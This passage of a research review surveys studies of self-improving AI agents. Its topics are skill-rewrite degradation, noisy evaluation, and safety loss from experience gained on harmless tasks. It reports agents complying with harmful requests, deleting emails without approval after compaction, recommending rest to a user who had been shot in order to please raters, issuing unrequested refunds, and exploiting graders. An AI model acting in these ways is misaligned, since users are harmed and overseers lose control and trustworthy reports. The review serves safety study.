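To test whether losing these items caused the drop in performance, which the survival rates don't show, Guo and colleagues took the skills from round thirty, removed any weakened or altered versions of lost items, and restored the original text. One version restored only the lost items outside the prior, another restored only the rest, and a third restored all of them.

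| Average pass rate | Original | After 30 rewrites | Other lost items restored | Items outside the prior restored | All restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Logic questions | 86.2% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| Medical calculations | 89.7% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |

Restoring the items outside the prior helped more than restoring the others on every benchmark, but there were also more of them to restore. On SkillsBench, the reported loss rates imply about 2,550 lost items outside the prior per model and 1,430 others, so restoring nearly twice as many items produced twice the recovery.

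In a deletion test that controlled for length, the researchers removed about a quarter of the text from the original skills, taking out either items outside the prior or the same number of words from the rest. Deleting the items outside the prior lowered the average pass rate of two models by 4.6 points, while deleting the other text raised it by 0.6. Each model attempted each task only once per version, and the difference amounts to seven tasks out of 87 for one model and two for the other. Together, the two tests are good evidence that losing the expert's unusual content causes much of the decline, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

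If the expert's text is the only source of this content, the safest edit may be to leave the wording alone. The researchers' method, SkillDiff, adds a bold tag to each item that appears in none of the ten self-written skills. It also adds a note at the top instructing the agent to carry the tagged items into its plan as written. This takes 21 model calls per skill and no test runs. All six models improved on SkillsBench, with pass rates an average of 4.8 points higher than with the untagged skill and gains from 1.1 to 12.6 points. The researchers did not try tagging randomly chosen items, so some of the gain may come from telling the agent to follow its skill more closely.

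### New lessons that overwrite old ones

A model that edits a skill after a real failure has more information, but it can still damage the existing skill. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used a strong "teacher" model to help a weaker "student" whose weights stayed fixed. When the student failed a task, an editing agent compared the two models' attempts and wrote a patch for the student's skill. The system kept the patch only if the student then passed that task.

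Even so, the skills deteriorated when the editing agent could not look up its earlier edits. Some rules kept changing to fit the latest case. A rule for reading numbers from documents first required the student to keep units, as in "10 mg", then to drop units that the question had already stated, and then changed again for currency. Other rules were useful for only one task. The spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules, some tied to particular cells such as P6:Q6. Edits could also destroy an earlier lesson. A patch for a different problem replaced the skill's method for calculating bonuses in income tiers with general advice to write executable code.

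With access to the history, the editing agent could check why each rule existed before changing it, and the spreadsheet skill ended up with six rules instead of 50. On new spreadsheet tasks, the student scored 24.3% with the six rules, 14.6% with the 50, and 9.3% with no skill. Removing the history also halved the score on a set of mathematics questions, from 54.8% to 27.4%, even though the skill had only five rules instead of four, so length wasn't the only problem.

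The same kind of loss can affect everything an agent has learned when its work changes. Yu, Yuan and colleagues, in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, call this capability erosion. Let $R_t$ be the agent's library after stage $t$, and $L_{\text{old}}$ its average error on earlier tasks. Erosion occurs when

$$L_{\text{old}}(R_t) > L_{\text{old}}(R_{t-1}).$$

They found it not only in skill libraries but also in saved memories, in model weights, and in workflows, the fixed sequences of steps that some agents follow. Their remedy, Capability-Preserving Evolution, looks for a new version $R$ that minimises

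$$L_{\text{new}}(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R, R_{t-1}),$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new tasks, $\Omega$ is a penalty for disturbing whatever the earlier tasks relied on, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. For a skill library, the system checks new skills against a record of earlier abilities, merges related skills to free space, and protects widely reused ones from deletion.

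The remedy helped skills only slightly. After agents had moved from algebra to geometry and then number theory, their scores in the three areas were 0.3 to 2.6 points higher with the remedy than without it. It helped workflows more. An agent using GPT-5.1 adapted its workflow to hard customer-service tasks, then returned to 68 simple ones and solved 35 with the remedy and 27 without it. Without the remedy, the workflow had accumulated so many checks that it could reject valid actions.

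### Task order and run-to-run noise

Chance events early in an agent's history can also have lasting effects. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save written memories, which are similar to skills but can also record general insights. They tested two memory methods on web-browsing tasks and ran each experiment three times. Saving memories increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memories and by 7.8 with a method called ReasoningBank.

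Task order also mattered. With the usual order, from easier to harder tasks, ReasoningBank raised the average pass rate on one benchmark by 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. With the tasks shuffled, performance fell by 4.5 points instead. In ordinary use, no one sorts an agent's tasks by difficulty.

An agent can turn a one-time workaround into a habit by saving it to memory. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated the distance between two places with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface and ignores roads. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method. The earlier in a run it did so, the more often it used the method afterwards.

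The agents also saved advice they couldn't follow in the test, such as asking the user to confirm an action when no user was there to reply. Ye and colleagues gave the model that wrote the memories more information, including the grading criteria, and told it to avoid such advice. These changes closed 31% of the gap caused by shuffling. But asking for confirmation might be a good habit in an office with real users.

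Skill files can be just as sensitive to the order of the episodes they are learned from. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compared methods that learned from the same five episodes in three different orders, and a different method performed best each time. Another self-improving system was more consistent. In *RRSI* (2026), which improves an agent's harness, two complete repetitions differed by at most 1.8 points on any of nine sets of tasks.

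### Rewrites tested against outcomes

Testing each rewrite can protect against these losses, but it is less effective when the feedback is noisy. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), agents that revised their skills using clean feedback improved by an average of 2.6 to 6.5 points across six benchmarks. With noisy feedback, they kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain.

Noise in ordinary tests may be enough to cause trouble. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, generated 100 skills and ran each one many times to estimate its true quality. A single run identified the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Judge models that read the full record of a run did no better.

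If selection is this poor, an agent can repeatedly accept rewrites because of lucky scores. Zeng and colleagues re-tested every version from 16 complete runs of two improvement methods. The agents' own scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the careful re-tests showed changes ranging from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. By the last round, the agents' true quality also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points. If each round adds an independent random change with variance $s^2$, the variance between runs after $t$ rounds is $ts^2$.

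Some published gains are large enough to stand out from this noise, but most of the large gains the researchers examined came from shortcuts. Adding a single sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. Often, that sentence told the agent to use the one answer format the grader accepted. When the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A noisy test can therefore fail to detect the loss of an expert's small but useful details and still reward a specification exploit.

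### Whether the lost items include the objective

None of these studies measured whether rewriting changes an agent's objectives. Guo and colleagues sorted the lost items by format, not by whether they stated goals, limits or prohibitions. Any link to objectives is therefore an inference.

Rewriting might cause objective drift because the expert knowledge that a model lacks probably includes local rules. Almost any model's skill for handling refunds would include checking the order number and being polite. It would not include a particular company's rules that a manager must approve refunds above £200 and that a complaint stays open until the customer has received the money. If rewriting removes rules like these first, the agent will gradually handle refunds as the model would by default. Losing the £200 limit is best described as a loss of safe behaviour, but losing the rule about open complaints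 is closer to objective drift because it changes when the agent considers a complaint resolved. Since models share so many gaps in their knowledge, libraries at different companies might drift towards similar defaults.

Guo and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had two models rewrite the written policies of an airline and a retailer. After thirty rounds, the pass rate on customer-service tasks had fallen from 64.0% to 25.6% for one model and from 72.6% to 18.9% for the other. Restoring the lost items outside the prior raised the pass rates to 48.2% and 37.8%, while restoring the other lost items gave only 23.2% and 19.5%. The local content clearly mattered, but the pass rate doesn't show whether an agent failed a task because it broke a prohibition, forgot a procedure or refused a valid request.

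More direct evidence comes from compaction, in which a model summarises a long conversation to free space in its context window. In *Governance Decay* (2026), no model broke a policy while the full text was in context, but after one summary the violation rate was 30%. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own policies, compared with 6 for safety norms that the models had learned in training. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user told an agent to get approval before deleting emails. After a summary, the agent deleted some without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. These results fit the inference, but they come from summaries of single conversations, not from skill libraries.

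When an agent breaks a rule that a rewrite dropped, the omission is not always the cause. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries often dropped a task's rules against cheating, but the agents had started to cheat before the first summary. To test skills directly, researchers could label each item in a skill as a goal, a limit or a procedure, have a model rewrite the skill many times, and then set tasks where the expert's rule and the model's default lead to different actions.

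Some rewriting methods already try to protect such rules. The prompt in *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026) tells the model to preserve thresholds and "do not" rules exactly. SkillZip, Bai and colleagues' method for shortening skills, first lists every trigger, rule and required output that a model can find in the text. It then accepts a shorter version only if that version covers the whole list, and it copies any unclear passage word for word. A rule that matters once a year gets the same protection as one that matters every day, whereas a test on sample tasks could easily miss the rarer rule. But this protection depends on the model identifying the rule when it makes the list.

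## Safety loss from ordinary, harmless experience

Most users never ask an agent for malware or help with fraud, so most skill libraries come from ordinary work. Experiments in which agents learn from malicious tasks can't show whether harmless tasks alone make an agent less safe, so researchers let an agent learn from harmless tasks and then give it harmful requests, with and without what it has learned. They usually report the refusal rate or the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the agent carries out.

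### Model, memory, tools and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four parts of an agent that can change as it improves itself: the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

To test changes to the model itself, the researchers used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and updates its own weights on the results. The training problems contained nothing harmful. After this training, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four models tested. One coding model refused 31.3% of 160 requests for malicious code before the training and 0.6% after it. When the researchers instead trained the same model to imitate its own correct solutions, its share of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with a fall to 63.5% under Absolute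 Zero.

SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and also trains its own weights. Before training, it refused a user's request to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to startle viewers. After training, it opened an image editor and began the task. Across 140 risky tasks, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Greater competence may explain some of that rise, because its success rate on ordinary tasks in the same image editor also rose, from 23.1% to 42.3%, but it can't explain why SEAgent stopped refusing the video request.

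The memory test is closer to a skill library because the weights stayed fixed. A coding agent, SE-Agent, worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. Its success on those problems rose from 46% to 60%. With the strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate on the malicious-code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

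To test tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a reusable tool, while the second needed a similar tool but carried a security risk. Eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In nearly half of these failures, the saved tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. No agent attempted the second task without having done the first, so the experiment had no baseline, and the agents might have been just as careless with newly written code. In a separate demonstration, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

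The workflow test used AFlow, which searches for the sequence of model calls that solves the most coding problems. The refusal rate on the malicious-code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and had the model pick one. In response to a request for a program that sends spam from hijacked computers, two of the answers only simulated contact with the attacker's server. The model picked the third, which did contact the server, because it was more complete.

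Three attempts also give the model three chances to comply. If it refused each one independently with a probability of 36.3%, it would refuse all three 4.8% of the time ($0.363^3$), close to the 5.6% observed. Refusals of the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that a workflow can become much less safe without any change in the model's inclinations.

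### Pleasing the rater

Shao and colleagues also used memory to test whether an agent would put its ratings ahead of its users' interests. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt defined a successful interaction as one the user scored 90 or higher, and included a record of past actions and their scores.

In a medical case, the record listed a 99% success rate for reassuring users and 1% for sending them to the emergency room, because earlier users had gone to hospital and found nothing seriously wrong. When a new user wrote that they had been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest, water and deep breathing, and cited these success rates as its reason. In a customer service case, the agent refunded a customer's last order when the customer had only asked what the exchange policy was.

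In one run, a judge model marked 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 answers as unsafe, compared with 23 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for GPT-5. With an empty memory, no model gave an unsafe answer, even though the prompt defined success the same way. Telling the agents to seek high scores therefore led to failures only when they also had a record of which actions had earned high scores.

However, the researchers wrote these records by hand and made them extremely lopsided. In a more realistic version, a customer service agent built its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its unsafe rate on ten test questions was stable until round 60 and then jumped. Shortly before the jump, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high score. This shows that one lucky reward can start the habit, but the test was very small and used a single model. The simulated raters may also have been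 worse than real customers. The paper prints only one rater prompt, for the sale of a drone, and it reserves high scores for an agent that lies about the product.

These cases come closer to objective drift than anything else in the study, because the agent's memory led it to pursue high scores instead of what the user needed. But the prompt had already made high scores the goal, so the agent may only have learned from its memory how to reach them. Keeping the records and removing the sentence about scores would help settle this, but Shao and colleagues don't report trying it.

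Biased ratings had a similar effect in Xie, Guo and colleagues' *MemEvoBench* (2026). Its memories are deliberately misleading, so it can't show the effect of a harmless history, but it separates the effect of storing answers from the effect of rating them. Nine models answered three rounds of related questions on subjects such as health and finance, and each answer was added to memory. Without ratings, the average share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in the first round (76.2%) and the third (75.2%). When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, the share rose from 76.2% to 85.5%.

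Xie and colleagues attribute the unsafe answers to memory, and the three models they retested without memory did answer these questions more safely. But on a second set of tasks, which involved tools, the two models they retested did about as badly without memory as with it.

### Harmless tasks on the web and in the home

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of harmless experience more directly, using seven models with fixed weights. Web agents saved reusable workflows from 812 harmless tasks on realistic copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services. Household agents did the same with 269 harmless chores in a simulated home. All the agents then faced harmful tasks they had not seen before.

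| Test | Harmful tasks | Average attack success before | Average after | Rise across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (web) | 100 | 47.1% | 59.0% | 6.0 to 14.0 points |
| Agent-SafetyBench (web tasks only) | 657 | 48.8% | 52.2% | 1.8 to 6.7 points |
| SafeAgentBench (household) | 269 | 22.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 to 11.9 points |

Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons. Even for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model on both web tests, it rose from 17% to 23% on BrowserART. When agents learned continuously with ReasoningBank, the memory method whose results depended heavily on task order, most of the safety loss came early and persisted. In a run of more than 800 steps, attack success rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

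Zhao and colleagues argue that this happens because an agent that has done only harmless tasks has stored plenty of advice on completing tasks but none on refusing them. In one example, an agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved three notes, about activating key components, finding and moving objects, and breaking a task into steps. It cited all three and planned to put the lit candle in the cabinet. Retrieving more notes at a time also made agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

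When experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one, annotators mostly blamed stored actions, either generic procedures or steps that are dangerous only in some settings. In the remaining cases, the notes had mainly helped the agent write its plan in a valid format, so the agent had previously been safe only because it was incompetent. These cases made up at most 17% of the total on BrowserART but 18% to 39% in the household test, depending on the model.

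The researchers then added experience from 50 harmful tasks. Records of the agent carrying out these tasks made it even less safe. Records of refusals largely prevented the rise in attack success, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse. In the household test, a mixture of both kinds of record gave results in between. The agents seem to have imitated whatever their memory contained, which supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

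### The same effect in skill libraries

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with skills, using five fairly small models and three benchmarks. In one case, a user asked an agent to microwave a mobile phone. The agent recognised the danger and refused when it had no skills, but when it had a harmless skill for handling objects, it mentioned the danger and switched the microwave on anyway.

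Skills distilled from harmless tasks raised average success on other harmless tasks by 10.3 points. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action by the same amount, from 43.1% to 53.4%. This share rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Skills written by experts raised it by 12.7 points.

In a further experiment, a model revised each library 100 times, and the system kept only revisions that improved results on harmless tasks. A careful developer might run a self-improving library this way. Success on harmless tasks rose by another 9.6 points on average, but the unsafe share rose by another 4.9 points. All ten libraries ended up less safe than they started. The selection rule did not measure safety, so it did not reject revisions for making harmful requests easier to carry out.

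### Longer prompts, weaker refusals or a new aim

Saved experience makes the prompt longer, and long prompts can degrade a model's behaviour whatever they contain. To check for this effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra system instructions of about the same length. For the five models they tested, average attack success on BrowserART was 41.2% with no experience, 53.4% with the notes and 42.6% with the padding. The household figures were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%. The control is incomplete because only the prompts with notes included an instruction to discuss each note "and then take action".

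Zhang and colleagues used two controls, and the second closes that gap by supplying real skills in the usual format but choosing them at random. Agents took unsafe actions on 43.1% of harmful requests with no skills, 39.1% with neutral text, 43.4% with random skills and 53.4% with relevant ones. On average, then, neither the extra length nor the presence of skills alone made agents less safe. These results also count against the idea that any additional text weakens a model's tendency to refuse. The effect depends on whether the text gives the agent usable steps for its current task.

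A test on one model, Qwen3-30B, supports this. The researchers either removed the steps from the relevant skills or replaced each skill with the original record of the task it came from.

| Unsafe action rate | Household | Online services | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Skills without their steps | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Original task records | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |
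| Full skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |

In the household test, the rate was about the same with the original records as with no skills. With the records, it was 2 points higher than with no skills for online services and 6 points higher for computer use. Turning the same experience into instructions added another 6 to 16 points. Much of the risk therefore seems to come from writing the skill, although the skills also differed from the records in length and wording.

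Shao and colleagues did not control for length, and their prompt with memory also encouraged the agent to use past strategies to complete the task. Prompt wording can change refusal rates. Before it had learned anything, the same Qwen2.5-72B model refused 46.3% of the malicious-code requests in one of their experiments and 36.3% in another. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a 45-point fall in refusals.

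Greater competence is harder to rule out as an explanation. An agent that fails before it reaches the dangerous step counts as safe in most of these tests, so a skill that helps it get further will make it look less safe. Reporting refusals separately from failures would solve the problem. Shao and colleagues did this in their memory test, which is the best evidence that experience changes what an agent is willing to do as well as what it can do.

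Little of this evidence shows that an agent's aims have changed. In most of the tests, the user asks for something harmful and the agent does it. The agent is still trying to complete the user's requests, as it was before it learned anything, but it refuses fewer harmful ones, which is a loss of safe behaviour. To find a change of objective, researchers would have to give agents harmless requests that allow both a safe method and an equally easy harmful one, and see whether experience makes them choose the harmful one. The rating cases come closest to this test, but in them the prompt supplied the goal.

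### How much safety the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy on each of their four routes. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training on 1,000 examples, told the agent with memories to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and told the model that picks between answers to avoid harmful ones.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
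|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory | Malicious-code requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow | Malicious-code requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The instruction about memories also cut unsafe answers in the rating cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the agent still solved 60% of its software problems. The instruction is worth using because it takes almost no effort, but most of the unsafe answers remain. For tools, the researchers tested a remedy against a different danger, in which agents packaged public software projects that contained hidden malicious code. Telling the agents to assess a project's safety first raised refusals from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also suggested scanning each new tool that agents write themselves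 and checking it again before reuse, but they did not test this.

Letting agents correct their memories may work better than warning them. On the questions in MemEvoBench, a safety prompt reduced unsafe first-round answers from 76.2% to 55.5% on average, while adding a tool for correcting misleading memories reduced them to 38.3%. The agents with this tool could also search the web, which probably helped. A false memory is also easier to correct than a harmless skill, which contains no error to find.

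Zhang and colleagues checked the agent's actions rather than changing its skills. A separate model, given the request and recent steps but not the skills, reviewed each action before it ran and ended the task if the action looked unsafe. With Qwen3-30B, this guard cut the unsafe action rate from 86.7% to 44.0% in the household test, from 30.7% to 6.9% with online services and from 66.2% to 20.0% in computer use. All three reduced rates are well below those of the same agent with neither skills nor a guard. The guard lowered success on harmless tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points, but the agent still did slightly better than it had without skills. The guard does not make the skills safer, so turning it off restores the full increase in risk.

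## What open-ended search shows about changing goals

In most of the experiments so far, people set the goal, and experience changed how the agent pursued it. Open-ended search lets the goal change and keeps producing new tasks or behaviours instead of stopping at a fixed target. Researchers in evolutionary computation took it up partly because they had found that pursuing a fixed goal can keep a search from reaching it.

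### Robots that did better without a goal

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that worked as a compass towards the exit. The obvious fitness function rewards a robot for finishing near the exit:

$$f = b - d,$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance to the exit when time runs out, and $b$ is a constant that keeps the score positive.

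The mazes had dead ends that ran close to the exit. A robot stuck in one of these scored well, while a robot that had started along the right path was often farther from the exit and scored badly. Selection therefore kept the stuck robots and discarded the ones on the right path. Researchers call an objective "deceptive" when it misleads a search in this way.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. The algorithm compares each robot's final position with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier positions. The novelty of robot $x$ is

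$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is its $i$th nearest neighbour, $k$ is the number of neighbours the researchers choose to count, and dist is the squared distance between two final positions. With $k = 3$, a robot whose neighbours are at squared distances of 1, 4 and 4 has a novelty of 3. One that ends in an empty corridor, with neighbours at 100, 120 and 140, has a novelty of 120. The most novel robots reproduce, and any robot above a set threshold joins the archive, so returning to the same place later earns little.

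The researchers kept all other settings the same and tried giving robots random scores. A run failed if it had not solved the maze after 250,000 trials.

| Maze | Rewarded for nearness | Rewarded for novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

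On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the search that rewarded nearness to the exit needed 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding nearness worked no better than assigning random scores. Other researchers later reported a similar gap in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017). In their hardest maze, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, and the search that rewarded nearness succeeded in none.

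These results count against one measure of progress more than against goals in general. Distance along the corridors would have guided the robots correctly, but nobody can calculate it without already knowing the route. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the broader claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps in choosing what to try next. That is plausible for problems nobody knows how to solve, but much less so for a job such as producing correct invoices, where each invoice can be checked against the order.

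Novelty search still depends on human aims, because the designer decides what counts as new. Describing each robot by its final position suited the maze task, since the goal was to reach a position. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places counted as identical. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path greatly increased the number of behaviours that counted as different, but the search worked about as well as it did with final position alone.

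The outer walls mattered much more. Without them, a robot could always reach a new place by wandering off in a slightly different direction, which taught it nothing about mazes.

### Stepping stones

A stepping stone is a solution that leads to a better one later, even though it may score badly and look nothing like the later one. Lehman and Stanley's example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems like moving away from the goal.

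They also evolved two-legged robots to walk. If the score is distance travelled, the best early robots are those that fall the furthest forward, and falling further doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards different ways of falling. Once the search has found the easy ones, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. The robots it produced walked significantly further than those selected for distance.

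Novelty search leaves the maze or the ground unchanged, however, which limits what it can find. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the problems change as well. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. It starts with one untrained walker on a flat course, and then repeats three operations:

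1. It makes new courses by slightly altering existing ones whose walkers score at least 200.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers from other courses on each course, and replaces the current walker if another does better.

A new course must meet a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate only has to satisfy, not maximise. In POET the condition is

$$50 \leq E(\theta) \leq 300,$$

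where $E(\theta)$ is the score on the new course $E$ of $\theta$, the walker paired with it. Walkers gain points for moving forward and lose 100 for falling, and a course counts as solved when a walker finishes it with at least 230. A score below 50 therefore suggests that the course is too hard to learn from, and a score above 300 that it is too easy. Among the courses that qualify, POET gives priority to those least like earlier ones. It keeps 20 active courses and removes the oldest to make room.

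The idea came from an earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, which evolved mazes alongside robots that tried to solve them. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. This ruled out any maze that no current robot could solve, even if one could soon have learned to. POET accepts such problems because it requires only a partial score.

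In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET then made a version of the course with small stumps and put a copy of the walker on it, but the copy kept tripping. After several hundred more rounds, the copy learned to stand up and jump. POET tried the copy on the original flat course, where it beat the croucher and replaced it. With 3,000 rounds of training, the upright walker reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the croucher. The croucher never learned to stand when the researchers trained it on flat ground alone.

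Such replacements were common. Each of three runs tested outside walkers on a course about 19,000 times, and roughly half of these tests found a better walker. When the researchers turned transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

### How much better than direct training?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the detours were necessary by training new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved. On courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers learned to move forward and then stop at the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

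The researchers also tried a gradual curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step towards the chosen course. It often worked for the easiest of three categories but fell well short on the other two.

Both comparisons favour POET because the researchers chose the targets from among its successes. They had a good reason, since POET isn't designed to reach any particular course, and they acknowledge that it "cannot guarantee reaching a particular preconceived target". The curriculum also received only as much training as POET had used on the winning walker's ancestors, which excludes the training used on all the unsuccessful branches. A run of POET took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The results are good evidence that an indirect search can reach targets that a direct one misses, but they don't show that it will reach the target someone wants.

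POET varied its courses but kept the same reward for moving forward efficiently without falling. Wang and colleagues argue that a truly open-ended search would eventually have to change the reward as well.

### Walking without feet

Searching for variety does not prevent exploits. The six-legged robot that walked upside down came from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best performer in each. The researchers wanted a stock of different gaits so that a robot with a broken leg could quickly switch to one that still worked. They defined the cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and looked for the fastest gait in every cell. They assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. Lehman and colleagues recount that the algorithm filled it, and that the researchers had to watch the video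 to see that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

The humanoid came from a similar search with a newer learning method. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, measured foot contact as

$$m_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \delta_i(s_t),$$

where $T$ is the length of the trial and $\delta_i(s_t)$ is 1 if foot $i$ is on the ground at step $t$ and 0 if not. Simulations of this kind normally end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers removed that rule to see what would happen. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with both feet off the ground almost all the time.

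Batra and colleagues describe the algorithm as looking for the fastest robot in each cell, so it still had a goal, although Dharna and colleagues present this as a search that rewarded new behaviour instead of success at the task. The search with the six-legged robot also had a goal, so neither case can show what happens when a search has none. Both show that a search for variety keeps solutions that a search for a single winner would throw away. In the earlier example of 100 candidate skills, five exploits that scored only 0.7 would all have missed the top ten. An archive with one place for each kind of behaviour would keep such an exploit if nothing else in its cell did better.

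Whether the robots were cheating is also debatable. Elbow-walking might be exactly what a robot with six broken feet needs.

A clearer case comes from the video game Pokémon Red, which Peter Whidden trained an agent to play. At first, he rewarded the agent only for novelty. The system stored reduced images of the screen and gave a reward whenever the current screen was unlike any of them. The agent quickly left the starting room, as Whidden had hoped, but then stopped in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and people kept combining into screens that counted as new. Watching them earned more reward than walking to the next town. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens for a reward.

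This agent had no destination it could fake reaching, but novelty was still a proxy for exploring the game. The flowers had much the same effect as the maze's missing outer walls, since both provided endless differences from which an agent could learn nothing.

### Creativity against control

Joel Lehman, who helped develop both novelty search and POET, later joined two colleagues in warning about the safety of such methods. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that creativity and control pull against each other, and they distinguish three things that can come apart:

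- The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, including that it should be safe.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive usually translates the ideal objective directly, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will produce something good. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, and it produced human intelligence without rewarding intelligence directly. Humans pursue things like food and sex, which once reliably led to surviving offspring but now often don't, as obesity and birth control show. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy,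 who sets the rules but doesn't decide what gets produced.

Prediction is difficult for the same reason. Small early differences can greatly change what follows, and designers can't list which stepping stones to forbid because nobody knows them in advance. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints that worked early on may stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep revising them.

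Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of what is valuable in human life comes from people departing from what evolution rewarded, such as by pursuing art, justice or friendship with no effect on reproduction. A search whose products pursue only what it rewards might therefore be worse than one whose products develop other aims. This is a reason not to treat every change of aim as a failure, but it gives designers no reason to expect the new aims to be good.

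Evidence on the strength of the conflict is mixed. People have bred tame foxes in only 30 generations, so directed selection can reshape what evolution produces. But the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues draw no firm conclusion and say they offer "few confident recommendations". They propose an experiment that runs a search for a while, splits it into several copies with different random events, and measures how far the copies diverge.

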